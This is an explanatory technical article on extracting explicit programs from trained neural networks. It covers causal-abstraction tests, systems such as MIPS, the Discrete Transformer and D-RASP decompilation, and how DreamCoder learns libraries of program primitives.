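# Learned program libraries and language-model programs as primitives for extracting algorithms from neural networks

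## What does it mean to extract an algorithm from a network, and why do primitives matter?

Mechanism extraction is the attempt to write down, as an explicit program, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write that program in advance. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often billions of them, and the finished network sorts lists or continues sentences by doing arithmetic with those weights. Someone can inspect every weight and still have little idea what the network is doing. A short program that performs the same computation would be far easier to read, and a person could use it to predict what the network will do on untried inputs.

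Writing such a program requires a language, and every language has *primitives*, operations that a program can use without defining them. So far researchers have mostly chosen the primitives by hand, but there are at least two alternatives. *Library learning* automatically builds new operations from patterns that recur in programs for many different tasks. A language model can also write candidate programs in a general language such as Python, so that researchers don't have to choose a small set of operations in advance. Computer scientists developed library learning to solve programming tasks, so its successes there are not yet evidence about networks.

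### Inside a transformer

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments, or single numbers and letters in small experiments) and maintains a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal computations, call these running vectors the *residual stream*. Every layer adds something to them. Leaving out some normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

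$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each step only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the encoded input plus the outputs of all earlier components, and a researcher can examine each output separately.

The attention term is a sum over several *attention heads*. For each position, a head computes a weight for each of the other positions, averages information from them using those weights, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, heads move information between positions, while MLPs process the information at each position separately.

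Much existing work stops at finding a *circuit*, the subset of heads, MLPs and connections that jointly produce some behaviour. A circuit isn't yet an algorithm. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* that a circuit usually applies to only one input length and one template, whereas a program can cover inputs of any length.

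### Three claims about an extracted program

A researcher who presents a program and calls it "what the network does" might mean things of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the program's outputs match the network's. Huang and colleagues measure this as *match accuracy*, the share of inputs on which the program gives the same answer as the network. They count an extraction as successful if match accuracy is at least 90% on randomly sampled inputs. Because the program is compared with the network rather than with the correct answer, a good program reproduces the network's mistakes.

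A program can pass that test and still compute its answers differently from the network. The stronger claim is that the program's intermediate steps correspond to states inside the network, so that changing a state has the effect the program predicts. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) states this claim as a set of axioms. It uses one function to translate the network's activations into the program's values and another to translate back. At each step, the translated activations should match the program's values. Replacing a network component with the corresponding program step, and feeding the translated result back into the network, should also leave the final output unchanged (*causal replacement*). The paper checks both conditions for single components and for the whole chain up to each point, because small errors at each step can add up to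 a large one.

Claims about an extracted program also differ in scope, the range of inputs they cover. *Verification* establishes a property for all inputs in a stated domain, whereas testing covers only a sample. Palumbo and colleagues regard agreement on every input as ideal but "much too strong in practice", so they ask for agreement with high probability. Scope is separate from depth, because someone could prove that a program's outputs match the network's on every possible input without learning anything about the network's internal steps.

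### Swapping a number in the middle of a sum

The usual way to test internal steps is the *interchange intervention*. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesized program computes $a = x + y$, then outputs $a + z$. The researcher guesses a location $L$ in the network where $a$ might sit, runs the network on (4, 5, 6), and saves the activations at $L$. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but partway through overwrites $L$ with the saved activations. Without the overwrite, the network would answer 6. If $L$ holds $x + y$ and the later layers use it as the program predicts, the network adds 9 and 3 and answers 12.

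One swap proves little, and this pair of inputs happens to be a good illustration of why. Suppose $L$ holds $y + z$ instead. Then the swapped-in value is 11, the network adds the original $x = 1$, and the answer is again 12. The same goes for $x + z$. Swapping in activations from (5, 9, 4) separates the hypotheses:

| What $L$ holds | Answer on (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | After a swap from (5, 9, 4) |
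|---|---|---|
| nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 17 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 14 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 18 |

Geiger and colleagues formally require agreement for every pair of inputs. Single digits give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, few enough for a computer to check them all. When this condition holds for all the program's intermediate values, the program is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning that interventions on the program mirror interventions on the network.

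Real networks are harder to match to a single program, even on this task. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model, until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 perfectly. They then scored candidate programs by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. An optimiser chose which part of the residual stream to swap. Up to layer 4, the residual stream holds the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it holds only the total. In the layers between, the program that adds the first two numbers first scores higher than the programs that start with either of the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But all three programs fit only partly.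 Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and they combine several programs into one that switches between them.

Passing the test wouldn't fully establish that a program is the network's algorithm either. Interventions rule out many programs, but more than one may remain. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different algorithms aligned causally with the same network.

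Few tasks have as few possible inputs as three-digit addition. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) trained small transformers to sort sequences of up to 100 tokens from an alphabet of 100 symbols. There are $10^{200}$ sequences of the full length, and the test set had 1,000. Even a perfect score on 1,000 random inputs is compatible with an error rate of nearly 0.4%, by the 95% confidence interval that Palumbo and colleagues use for their axioms. That bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test set. Ruling out the remaining errors takes formal verification, a proof about the network itself, which is much harder than testing.

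### Primitives, and how a program search ranks candidates

All of these tests need a candidate program. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the standard account of where candidates come from in program synthesis, the study of software that writes programs. A library of primitives forms a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. Each task is a set of input-output pairs. A *proposer* generates programs in the DSL until one maps every input to its output. The proposer might be a brute-force enumeration, a search guided by a neural network, or a language model.

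Usually many programs do. One of them is a lookup table that lists the given pairs and is useless for anything else. To choose among them, the search maximises

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{program}) + \log P(\text{program} \mid \text{library}).$$

The left-hand term measures fit. In ordinary program synthesis, $P(\text{data} \mid \text{program})$ is 1 if the program reproduces all the pairs and 0 otherwise. The right-hand term is a prior, which measures how plausible the program is before seeing the data. Each primitive in the library has a probability, and the program's prior is the product of the probabilities of the primitives it uses. Each extra call multiplies the prior by a number no greater than 1, so longer programs are less probable. The negative logarithm of the prior is the program's *description length*. A lookup table fits the data perfectly, but it is long, so it scores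 lower than a shorter program that also fits.

Mechanism extraction can use this rule with some changes. The data become the network's own outputs, right or wrong. The all-or-nothing fit term must be dropped, since it would reject a program that agrees with the network on 99% of inputs. A harder problem is that the rule, applied to outputs, rewards a compact summary of behaviour, and a trained network may not compute its answers in the most compact way. A high score therefore makes a program worth testing with interventions but doesn't replace those tests.

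The prior also governs what a search can find at all. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, give a rule of thumb:

$$\text{search effort} \approx \text{breadth}^{\text{depth}}$$

Depth is the size of the program, and breadth is the number of plausible primitives at each step in writing it. With ten plausible primitives at each step, there are $10^8$ programs of eight calls and $10^{18}$ programs of eighteen.

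### One function, with and without "sort"

RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues designed to mirror the transformer, is a good test case. Its `select` operation compares all pairs of positions and marks those that satisfy a condition, and `aggregate` averages values over the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head, while elementwise arithmetic corresponds to an MLP. RASP also provides a `sort` function, so a program can sort its input with the single call `sort(tokens, tokens)`.

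Without `sort`, the program has to describe a procedure:

1. For each position, mark every position that holds a smaller value, or an equal value further to the left.
2. Count the marks. The count is the place where the value belongs in the sorted list.
3. For each place in the output, mark the position whose count equals it, and fetch the value from there.

For the list 7, 2, 5, the counts are 2, 0 and 1, so the 2 goes to the front, the 5 to the middle and the 7 to the end. Written out, this sort takes eight operations: four uses of `select`, an "and", an "or", a count and an `aggregate`. Weiss and colleagues define the count itself using `select`, `aggregate` and some arithmetic, so expanding it brings the total to about eighteen.

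Suppose we have ten equally probable operations, including the count but not `sort`, and we ignore the choice of arguments. Under the scoring rule, the eight-operation program has a prior of $10^{-8}$. If we add `sort` as an eleventh operation, the one-call program computes the same function with a prior of 1/11, about nine million times higher, and an enumerative search reaches it within eleven tries.

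Extra primitives also enlarge the search. Adding `sort` to a language of ten operations roughly doubles the number of eight-call programs ($1.1^8 \approx 2.1$), which makes programs that don't use `sort` harder to find. A few dozen unhelpful additions would make the search impractical. Grand and colleagues note that leaving out a key primitive may make complex tasks unsolvable, while including superfluous ones may make the search intractable. Useful primitives can shorten programs considerably. Ellis and colleagues report a list-sorting program that takes five calls in a library their system had learned and 32 in its starting primitives. They estimate that brute-force search for the longer version would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

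Any correct sorting program will do for a programming task, but explaining a network requires identifying which of several ways to sort it uses. From one transformer, Huang and colleagues extracted a program that outputs the list one number at a time, at each step picking the smallest number larger than the current one. Weiss and colleagues found that transformers with a single layer also learned to sort, with attention spread almost evenly over the input. They infer that these networks use something like bucket sort, in which they count how often each symbol of the alphabet occurs and then work out locally which symbol belongs at each place. Both methods differ from the three-step procedure above.

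In a language that contains `sort`, the best-scoring description of any accurate sorting network is the one-word program `sort`. It matches the network almost perfectly and is as short as a program can be, but it leaves out how the network sorts, which is what the researcher wanted to know. Primitives coarser than the network's own steps hide the mechanism. Much finer primitives can express it, but only in a program so long that no search finds it, and some other program may look simpler. The choice of primitives therefore affects which explanation a search finds, as well as how it reads.

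### Who supplies the vocabulary

At present, an expert usually proposes the candidate algorithm. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) observes that most applications of causal abstraction test a high-level model that a person has proposed. This works for two-digit addition, because people already know how to add, but it works badly for a network that predicts how proteins fold, because no one has a good list of candidate procedures.

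Saulus and colleagues try to learn the high-level model directly from a network's activations, and apply the method to five small networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. The method produces a graph of unnamed factors, which they then compare with concepts that a person still has to supply, such as "divisible by 2" and "divisible by 3".

Library learning and language models are two ways to get primitives without designing them all by hand. A system like DreamCoder builds new primitives from programs it has already written, though it needs starting primitives and a supply of tasks. A language model writing Python needs neither, but almost anything it writes can count as an explanation, and proving that a given explanation holds for all inputs may be harder. It is still unclear whether either approach can recover the steps a network actually takes, and how much harder the resulting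 explanations would be to check.

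## How far do primitives chosen by researchers get?

Hand-written vocabularies already work on small networks that do one task each. Several systems extract correct, runnable programs from such networks, and one of these systems works on ordinary transformers. Only some of the systems' failures come from a poor choice of primitives, and a learned vocabulary could fix only those.

### From a recurrent network to Python

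Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It works on recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a *hidden state*, a vector holding whatever the network needs to remember:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the current input and $y_i$ the current output. Extracting a program means finding short formulas for $f$ and $g$.

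MIPS trains its own networks rather than explaining existing ones. To get a network that will be easy to explain, it searches for the smallest architecture that reaches 100% test accuracy, with five random seeds at each size it tries. Of the benchmark's 62 tasks, 16 needed only one hidden dimension, and the most demanding needed 81.

Even a minimal network has weights that look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix leaves the outputs unchanged if the weights applied to that state are adjusted to undo the multiplication. MIPS uses this freedom to convert the weights to a standard form with many zeros and whole numbers. The resulting program for "sum of the last five numbers" keeps those numbers in five variables and adds them up, whereas without this step it contains updates like `next_b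 = b-c-d-e+x+480`.

MIPS next turns continuous hidden states into discrete ones. On tasks with bits or integers, the hidden states from all the training sequences tend to fall into tight clusters. The network then behaves like a *finite state machine*, which has a limited set of states and a table giving the next state for each state and input. If the clusters encode integers, MIPS decodes them with an *integer autoencoder*, which looks for a regular grid. Suppose the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so each state is $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ = 1, 2, 4 or 5, and MIPS replaces the state with $k$. If the clusters encode bits, MIPS tries every assignment of clusters to bit strings and keeps the one that gives the shortest Python program.

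At this point $f$ and $g$ are lookup tables, and MIPS uses hand-chosen primitives to search for formulas that reproduce them. For bits, MIPS writes the table as a combination of "and", "or" and "not", which is always possible, and looks for a shorter formula if the function depends only on how many inputs are 1. For integers, it tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it tries every formula of up to six symbols built from variables, constants and ten operations, among them addition, multiplication, absolute value and remainder. MIPS then puts the formulas into a Python template with a loop over the inputs.

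For the addition of two binary numbers, the core of the result is two lines:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

The variables `c` and `d` are the current digits of the two numbers, `b` is the carry and `a` is the output digit. The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program adds with carrying, as taught in school. Michaud and colleagues translated it by hand into Dafny, a language with an automated theorem prover, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program, and the claim that the network does the same still rests on tests.

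The program that MIPS extracted for "and" is less elegant, but it is better evidence that MIPS describes networks and not just tasks. A person would write "and" as a single operation, whereas this program has two state bits and updates one of them with a six-clause formula. Tracing the formula by hand shows that the extra clauses make the state also record whether both inputs were 0 one step earlier, whenever the two current inputs differ. The output never depends on that record, so a search for the shortest program that computes "and" would not need to include it. The record therefore seems to reflect how this particular network organised its hidden state.

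MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, producing a program with 100% accuracy for each. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from example inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The comparison, from January 2024, is now out of date, and GPT-4 Turbo saw one pair of ten-item lists per task and had three attempts. It showed that a program could be extracted from a network's weights when a language model at the time couldn't guess it from examples.

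Michaud and colleagues trace most of the failures to the step before the formula search. In some networks, noise puts a few wrong integers into the lookup table. A person can still see the intended formula, but MIPS accepts only a formula that fits every entry it checks. Other networks, such as those that find the most frequent number in a list, store continuous quantities instead of discrete states, so they have no grid for MIPS to find.

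Modular addition helps separate these causes. MIPS found `(b+a)%3` for running sums modulo 3 but failed for modulo 4 to 8. Its list of operations included the remainder, and the formula for modulo 4 is no longer than the one for modulo 3. But the networks it failed on were messier. The smallest network for modulo 3 had one hidden dimension and the one for modulo 8 had 67, so a better list of operations probably wouldn't have helped.

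### Putting the vocabulary into the architecture

MIPS depends on hidden states that form clean clusters, which transformers rarely have. They tend to store many features in overlapping directions of the same vector. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents one way around this, a modified transformer called the Discrete Transformer. It builds on an earlier restricted architecture called Transformer Programs and is designed so that every part corresponds to something a program could contain.

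Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component adds new entries to the list without changing the old ones. An attention head can only copy one number from one position. The MLP consists of small units that each take two numbers and return one. During training, each component starts with a blend of all available inputs, and a gradually falling "temperature" narrows the blend to specific ones. Afterwards, Zhang and colleagues check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For the MLP units, they use PySR, which searches for arithmetic formulas that fit data.

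The extracted programs reach 100% accuracy on 20 of 24 integer tasks, about the same as MIPS on the tasks they share. They also handle five tasks with real-valued quantities, such as a damped oscillator, which MIPS can't represent. But the benchmark leaves out tasks whose rules don't fit PySR's standard operators, such as recognising palindromes, so these results can't show much about missing primitives.

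The choice of operators also affects how a program reads. To test whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, MIPS uses the Boolean operation `^`. PySR works with arithmetic, so the Discrete Transformer's program for the same function is $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$.

More importantly, the architecture affects which algorithm the network learns. On the task of returning the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally learns to compute $x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLP units, the network learned an attention head that picks out the larger number and copies it. They present this as a way to steer the search for algorithms, which is reasonable if the goal is to find a program. It's a problem for someone who wants to know how an existing transformer works, because the extracted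 algorithm describes a different network, one whose design already includes the researchers' assumptions about what a step should look like.

### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues leave the architecture alone. They train small GPT-2-style transformers in the standard way, with one to four layers, and then rewrite them in D-RASP ("decompiled RASP"), a dialect of the RASP language. A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which encode the token and the position at each place in the sequence as *one-hot* vectors (all zeros except for a single 1). It has four main operations:

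- `select` compares a query at position $i$ with a key at position $s$ and returns a score, $\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$. The matrix $A$ determines which pairs score highly. A simpler version scores the keys alone.
- `aggregate` turns those scores into weights with the softmax function and takes a weighted average over the current and earlier positions.
- `element_wise_op` applies some function $f$ at each position separately, as an MLP does.
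- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token.

Huang and colleagues needed a new dialect of RASP because the original's yes-or-no `select` doesn't capture the graded weights of real attention heads.

The translation has one obstacle, *layer normalisation*. Before a component reads the residual stream, the network rescales the vector to a standard spread. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the contributions of earlier components can't be pulled apart. Huang and colleagues replace it with a constant factor $\gamma'$:

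$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

If this barely changes the network's behaviour, the network satisfies what they call the linear layer norm assumption.

The rest is algebra. In the first layer, the stream at each position is $E\,\mathrm{token} + P\,\mathrm{pos}$, where $E$ and $P$ are the network's embedding matrices. An attention head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ computes its score by multiplying two such sums, so the score splits into four terms. The term that compares tokens with tokens is

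$$\mathrm{token}(i)^\top \left(E^\top Q^\top K E\right) \mathrm{token}(s).$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each token in the alphabet, so a reader can look up how strongly a 7 attends to a 9 without interpreting the network's internal dimensions. Each of the four terms becomes a `select`, and the same expansion works layer by layer. Huang and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds exactly, the program computes the same outputs as the network.

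The theorem holds because $A$ and $f$ can be anything, which makes D-RASP's operations general enough to express any network of this type that meets the assumption. The theorem guarantees that an equivalent program exists, but that program may not be readable.

The first version of the program is also far too long. For a network with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000 over four layers, because each head copies every earlier variable and the translation then passes each result through the MLP separately. Each `select` operation takes a pair of variables, so the fourth layer alone has about 16 million `select` operations.

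To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues use causal pruning. They put an adjustable gate on every connection. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a learned constant, which carries no information about the input. An optimiser closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to the original network's. Pruning starts with connections between whole components and then moves to individual paths and `select` terms, so the full program never has to be written out.

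The largest reduction was for the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string. The program extracted from a one-layer network had 56 lines, and the one from a four-layer network had 16,201,616. Both shrank to the same three lines, which average all the tokens seen so far, use the averages as scores, and output the token with the highest score.

### A copying program, line by line

Another network learned to copy a string in which no token appears twice. The extracted program, slightly simplified, is short enough to follow in full:

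```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=(favour the end marker))
7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the input is 7, 2, 5, followed by a separator, and the network has already output the 7. It now has to output the 2.

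For each position, line 1 selects the position before it, and line 2 copies the token there into `a1`. `a1` then holds 7 at the token 2, 2 at the token 5, and 5 at the separator.

Line 3 looks for a position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, the newly written 7. The only match is the position of the 2. Line 4 fetches the token from that position, and line 5 passes it on as the prediction, so the network outputs 2. At the next step, the current token is 2, the match is the position of the 5, and the network outputs 5.

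After the 5, the matching position is the separator, which isn't part of the string. No ordinary token gets a high score, so the constant in line 6 makes the program output the end marker. To start the copy, the program also needs a special rule that fetches the first token of the string at the separator. I omitted this rule from the listing above for readability.

Researchers had already found this pattern in real language models and named it the *induction head*. They had also predicted that transformers would copy this way. Here an automatic procedure found the pattern without using that prediction, and every `select` and `project` in the program matches an entry in the researchers' library. The program agrees with the network on 94% of inputs.

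### How often extraction succeeds

Huang and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 150. Their 90% threshold for a successful extraction is fairly strict because an input counts as a match only if the program and the network agree at every position scored during training.

| | Networks kept their accuracy on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
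|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks (11) | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages (17) | 14 | 9 |

A formal language is a set of strings that follow some rule, such as properly nested brackets, and the network must predict which symbols could come next. On the six remaining tasks and languages, no network handled longer inputs, and none of the extractions worked.

These figures describe the best case, since Huang and colleagues kept the network that generalised best for each task. When they retrained with ten random seeds, generalising and being decompilable were strongly but not perfectly linked. For example, on the task of copying strings with no repeated pairs of tokens, all ten networks handled longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled.

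The results across seeds also give some reason to trust the programs. All ten networks for the most-frequent-letter task gave the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections. The method can also distinguish networks that behave alike. For strings with unrepeated pairs, a network saved partway through training matches the two tokens of a pair separately and adds the scores. By the end of training, its MLP combines three neighbouring tokens into one joint code, which the network uses for matching. Accuracy had hardly changed, so comparing outputs would have missed the difference.

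### What is in the library

Pruning leaves a short program whose matrices and functions are still just numbers. The library gives names to some of them. Huang and colleagues wrote it by hand:

| Where it applies | Library entries |
|---|---|
| Matrices in `select` | same value; shifted by one or two places; every second or third place; a particular marker; prefer early; prefer late; no preference |
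| Matrices in `project` | same token; end marker; no preference |
| Functions of one variable | leave unchanged; sharpen; harden (keep only the largest entry); compare the shares of 0 and 1; detect that one token dominates |
| Functions of several variables | keep one of them; combine them into a joint code |

To name an MLP, the procedure applies each candidate function to the MLP's inputs, fits the best linear map from the result to the MLP's real output, and puts this substitute into the network in place of the MLP (causal replacement). It accepts the best candidate if match accuracy stays at 90% or above. For matrices, it tries the list entries in order and takes the first that keeps at least 95% of the pruned program's match accuracy.

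Across the published programs, library primitives account for 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations. Most operations therefore remain as matrices or functions that a person has to interpret from a plot. Huang and colleagues simplify the remaining matrices by pushing their entries towards zero and whole numbers, and they suggest adding a new primitive whenever someone finds one by inspection.

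Forcing an operation into the vocabulary can also make a program less faithful. Average match accuracy was 95% both before and after substitution, but it fell from 94% to 86% in one program for counting and from 92% to 80% in one for finding the majority in three interleaved strings. Both results are below the 90% threshold for success.

### Which failures come from the vocabulary?

Sorting is the clearest example of an algorithm that the library couldn't express. The network's `select` matrix gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one. No library entry does this. The entries test for equality, a fixed shift or a multiple, or they ignore the current token, so Huang and colleagues had to read the rule off a heatmap.

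The MLP in the same program was harder to name for a different reason. The researchers plotted twelve sample inputs next to the outputs and saw that it "hardens" its input, turning a blurred mixture of numbers into a single choice. The library includes hardening, but the automatic match failed, probably because the MLP also does something else. When no larger number is left, attention spreads over the whole input, and the MLP outputs the end marker. The library has no primitive that combines the two behaviors. Plain hardening would probably pick whichever number had slightly more weight, and one wrong token at the end of a list is enough to make the match fail for that input.

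The program for reversing a string has a similar problem. Several of its matrices closely resemble library entries, but only one was close enough to replace with one, possibly because the network treats separators and other markers in ways that no entry covers.

The library's design relies on an assumption that fails for counting. To continue 12, 13, 14, the network uses a `project` matrix that maps every number to the next one. The library includes a shifted match of this kind, but only for `select`. Huang and colleagues left it out for `project`, reasoning that the tokens in a vocabulary have no natural order, which is true of letters and words but not of the numbers in this task.

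The extraction still succeeded in all these cases, because D-RASP uses an unnamed matrix or function when a primitive is missing. Somebody then has to interpret that matrix or function, which is manageable for a five-line program but would not be for one with thousands of lines.

Adding matrices or functions to the library could not have helped with the five formal languages on which extraction failed outright. In all five, the networks stopped behaving normally when layer normalisation was replaced with a fixed scaling, which happens before the procedure uses the library. Allowing normal layer normalisation wouldn't have been an easy fix either, because most of these networks still needed a large share of their connections.

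One of the five may reflect a limit of D-RASP itself rather than of the library. It consists of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Earlier theoretical work showed that C-RASP, a related language based on counting, can't express this rule, and Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of D-RASP is equivalent to C-RASP. The network still got every test string right, perhaps because the test set contained few hard cases.

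Huang and colleagues argue that networks that break down on longer inputs probably rely on tangled heuristics, so there is no short program to find. They tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor beyond them. When the program had to match the network only at the training lengths, three became decompilable and three did not. The three failures support their view, but whether a short program exists depends on the language it is written in. A network that looks tangled when described with `select` and `aggregate` could have a compact description that uses operations nobody has thought to include.

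A learned library could most directly improve on Huang and colleagues' entries by naming more of the operations, the large majority of which they leave unnamed. It would have to do this without lowering match accuracy and without a person studying heatmaps first. Recovering the five languages lost to layer normalisation would require changing the underlying operations, not just their names.

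## How can a program-writing system learn its own primitives?

Huang and colleagues had to study heatmaps to find operations that their library lacked. DreamCoder finds new operations automatically, though for ordinary programming tasks. Ellis and colleagues give it a set of tasks and a starting language. It returns the language extended with functions that recur across the solutions, and a neural network that guides the search for programs.

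### Three alternating phases

DreamCoder starts with tasks but no solutions. A task might be several unsorted lists, each paired with its sorted version. The system then cycles through three phases, which Ellis and colleagues name after waking and sleeping.

In the *wake* phase, DreamCoder searches for programs. For each task $x$ in the training set $X$, it looks for the program $\rho_x$ that scores highest under the current library $L$:

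$$\rho_x = \arg\max_{\rho}\; P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid L].$$

Program synthesis usually scores a program by multiplying its fit to the data by its prior probability. A neural guide, $Q(\rho \mid x)$, takes the examples as input and sets the order in which the search tries programs. DreamCoder keeps up to five solutions per task. *babble* (2022), which describes a later library learner, explains that keeping several variants of each program makes solutions to different tasks more likely to share code.

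In the *abstraction* phase, DreamCoder holds the solutions fixed and changes the library:

$$L = \arg\max_{L}\; P[L] \prod_{x \in X} \;\max_{\rho \text{ a refactoring of } \rho_x} P[x \mid \rho]\, P[\rho \mid L].$$

A *refactoring* of a program is a different program that computes the same thing. For input-output tasks, every stored solution has $P[x \mid \rho] = 1$, so taking negative logarithms leaves a sum of description lengths to minimise:

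$$\underbrace{-\log P[L]}_{\text{library}} \;+\; \sum_{x} \;\min_{\rho \text{ a refactoring of } \rho_x} \underbrace{-\log P[\rho \mid L]}_{\text{rewritten program}}.$$

The prior $P[L]$ shrinks exponentially with the total size of the functions in the library. A new function therefore has to shorten the programs enough to outweigh the size of its own definition. DreamCoder adds the function that improves the score most, then repeats until no addition helps.

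In the *dreaming* phase, DreamCoder trains the guide for the next round of search:

$$\text{train } Q(\rho \mid x) \approx P[\rho \mid x, L], \quad \text{with } x \text{ drawn from } X \text{ or invented using } L.$$

A better library shortens the solutions to harder tasks, so the next wake phase can find them, and those solutions contain new patterns to add to the library. But each phase improves only one part of the system while the others stay fixed, so the process can settle on a decent library and miss a better one.

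### How `map` comes out of two programs

Most of the difficulty is in the word "refactoring". Ellis and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks, doubling every element of a list and subtracting one from every element. In their example language, `car` returns the first element of a list, `cdr` returns the rest, `cons` puts an element at the front, and `nil` is the empty list. The symbol λ introduces a function, and `Y` lets a function call itself, here under the name `again`. The wake phase finds these solutions (with the variables renamed for readability):

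```
double:    (Y (λ (again items) (if (nil? items) nil
             (cons (+ (car items) (car items)) (again (cdr items))))))

subtract:  (Y (λ (again items) (if (nil? items) nil
             (cons (- (car items) 1) (again (cdr items))))))
```

Both programs follow the same plan. They stop if the list is empty, and otherwise change the first element and continue with the rest. But the only complete expressions they share are small ones like `(nil? items)` and `(again (cdr items))`, which aren't worth naming. The useful shared part has a gap where each program changes the first element. The code that fills this gap can't simply be passed in from outside, because it refers to `items`, which exists only inside the loop.

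DreamCoder gets around this by rewriting the doubling program:

```
((λ (f) (Y (λ (again items) (if (nil? items) nil
     (cons (f (car items)) (again (cdr items)))))))
 (λ (z) (+ z z)))
```

The subtraction program has a refactoring with the same first two lines, followed by `(λ (z) (- z 1))`. Both programs now contain those two lines as a complete expression, which defines `map`, a standard function that applies a given operation to each element of a list. With `map` in the library, the solutions shrink to `(map (λ (z) (+ z z)))` and `(map (λ (z) (- z 1)))`.

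Counting symbols, and ignoring the λs and the variable names that follow them, shows when the addition pays off:

| | Without `map` | Rewritten, before naming `map` | With `map` in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double each element | 14 | 15 | 4 |
| Subtract one from each | 13 | 15 | 4 |
| Definition of `map` | – | – | 12 |
| Total | 27 | 30 | 20 |

Rewriting makes both programs longer at first, so a system that shortened programs one at a time would never find `map`. The gain also depends on having more than one task. For doubling alone, `map` and the program that uses it would take 16 symbols, two more than the original. DreamCoder's actual measure weights each function by its probability and includes a small penalty for each one added, but the trade-off is the same.

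### A hundred trillion programs in a million nodes

To find refactorings, DreamCoder runs program evaluation backwards. Evaluating `((λ (x) (+ x x)) 5)` means substituting 5 for `x`, which gives `(+ 5 5)`. Going the other way, DreamCoder starts from `(+ 5 5)` and pulls out the 5. Each of the two 5s can either stay or become a variable, so there are four results:

```
((λ (x) (+ 5 5)) 5)      ((λ (x) (+ x 5)) 5)
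((λ (x) (+ 5 x)) 5)      ((λ (x) (+ x x)) 5)
```

Getting to `map` takes two backward steps. One separates `(car items)` from the operation on it, and the other moves the operation out of the loop. DreamCoder allows up to three steps, because without a limit any program has infinitely many refactorings. Even with this limit, the `map` example has about $10^{14}$ refactorings, and listing them would take centuries.

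DreamCoder stores them in a *version space*, a structure that can hold a choice wherever a program would hold a single expression. It needs only one tree for the four programs above:

```
((λ (x) (+ {5 or x} {5 or x})) 5)
```

The saving grows quickly because each independent two-way choice doubles the number of programs represented but only lengthens the tree. Ten such choices represent 1,024 programs, and 47 represent more than $10^{14}$. Real refactorings are less regular, but Ellis and colleagues report that a structure with $10^6$ nodes, which takes minutes to build, represents all $10^{14}$ refactorings in the `map` example.

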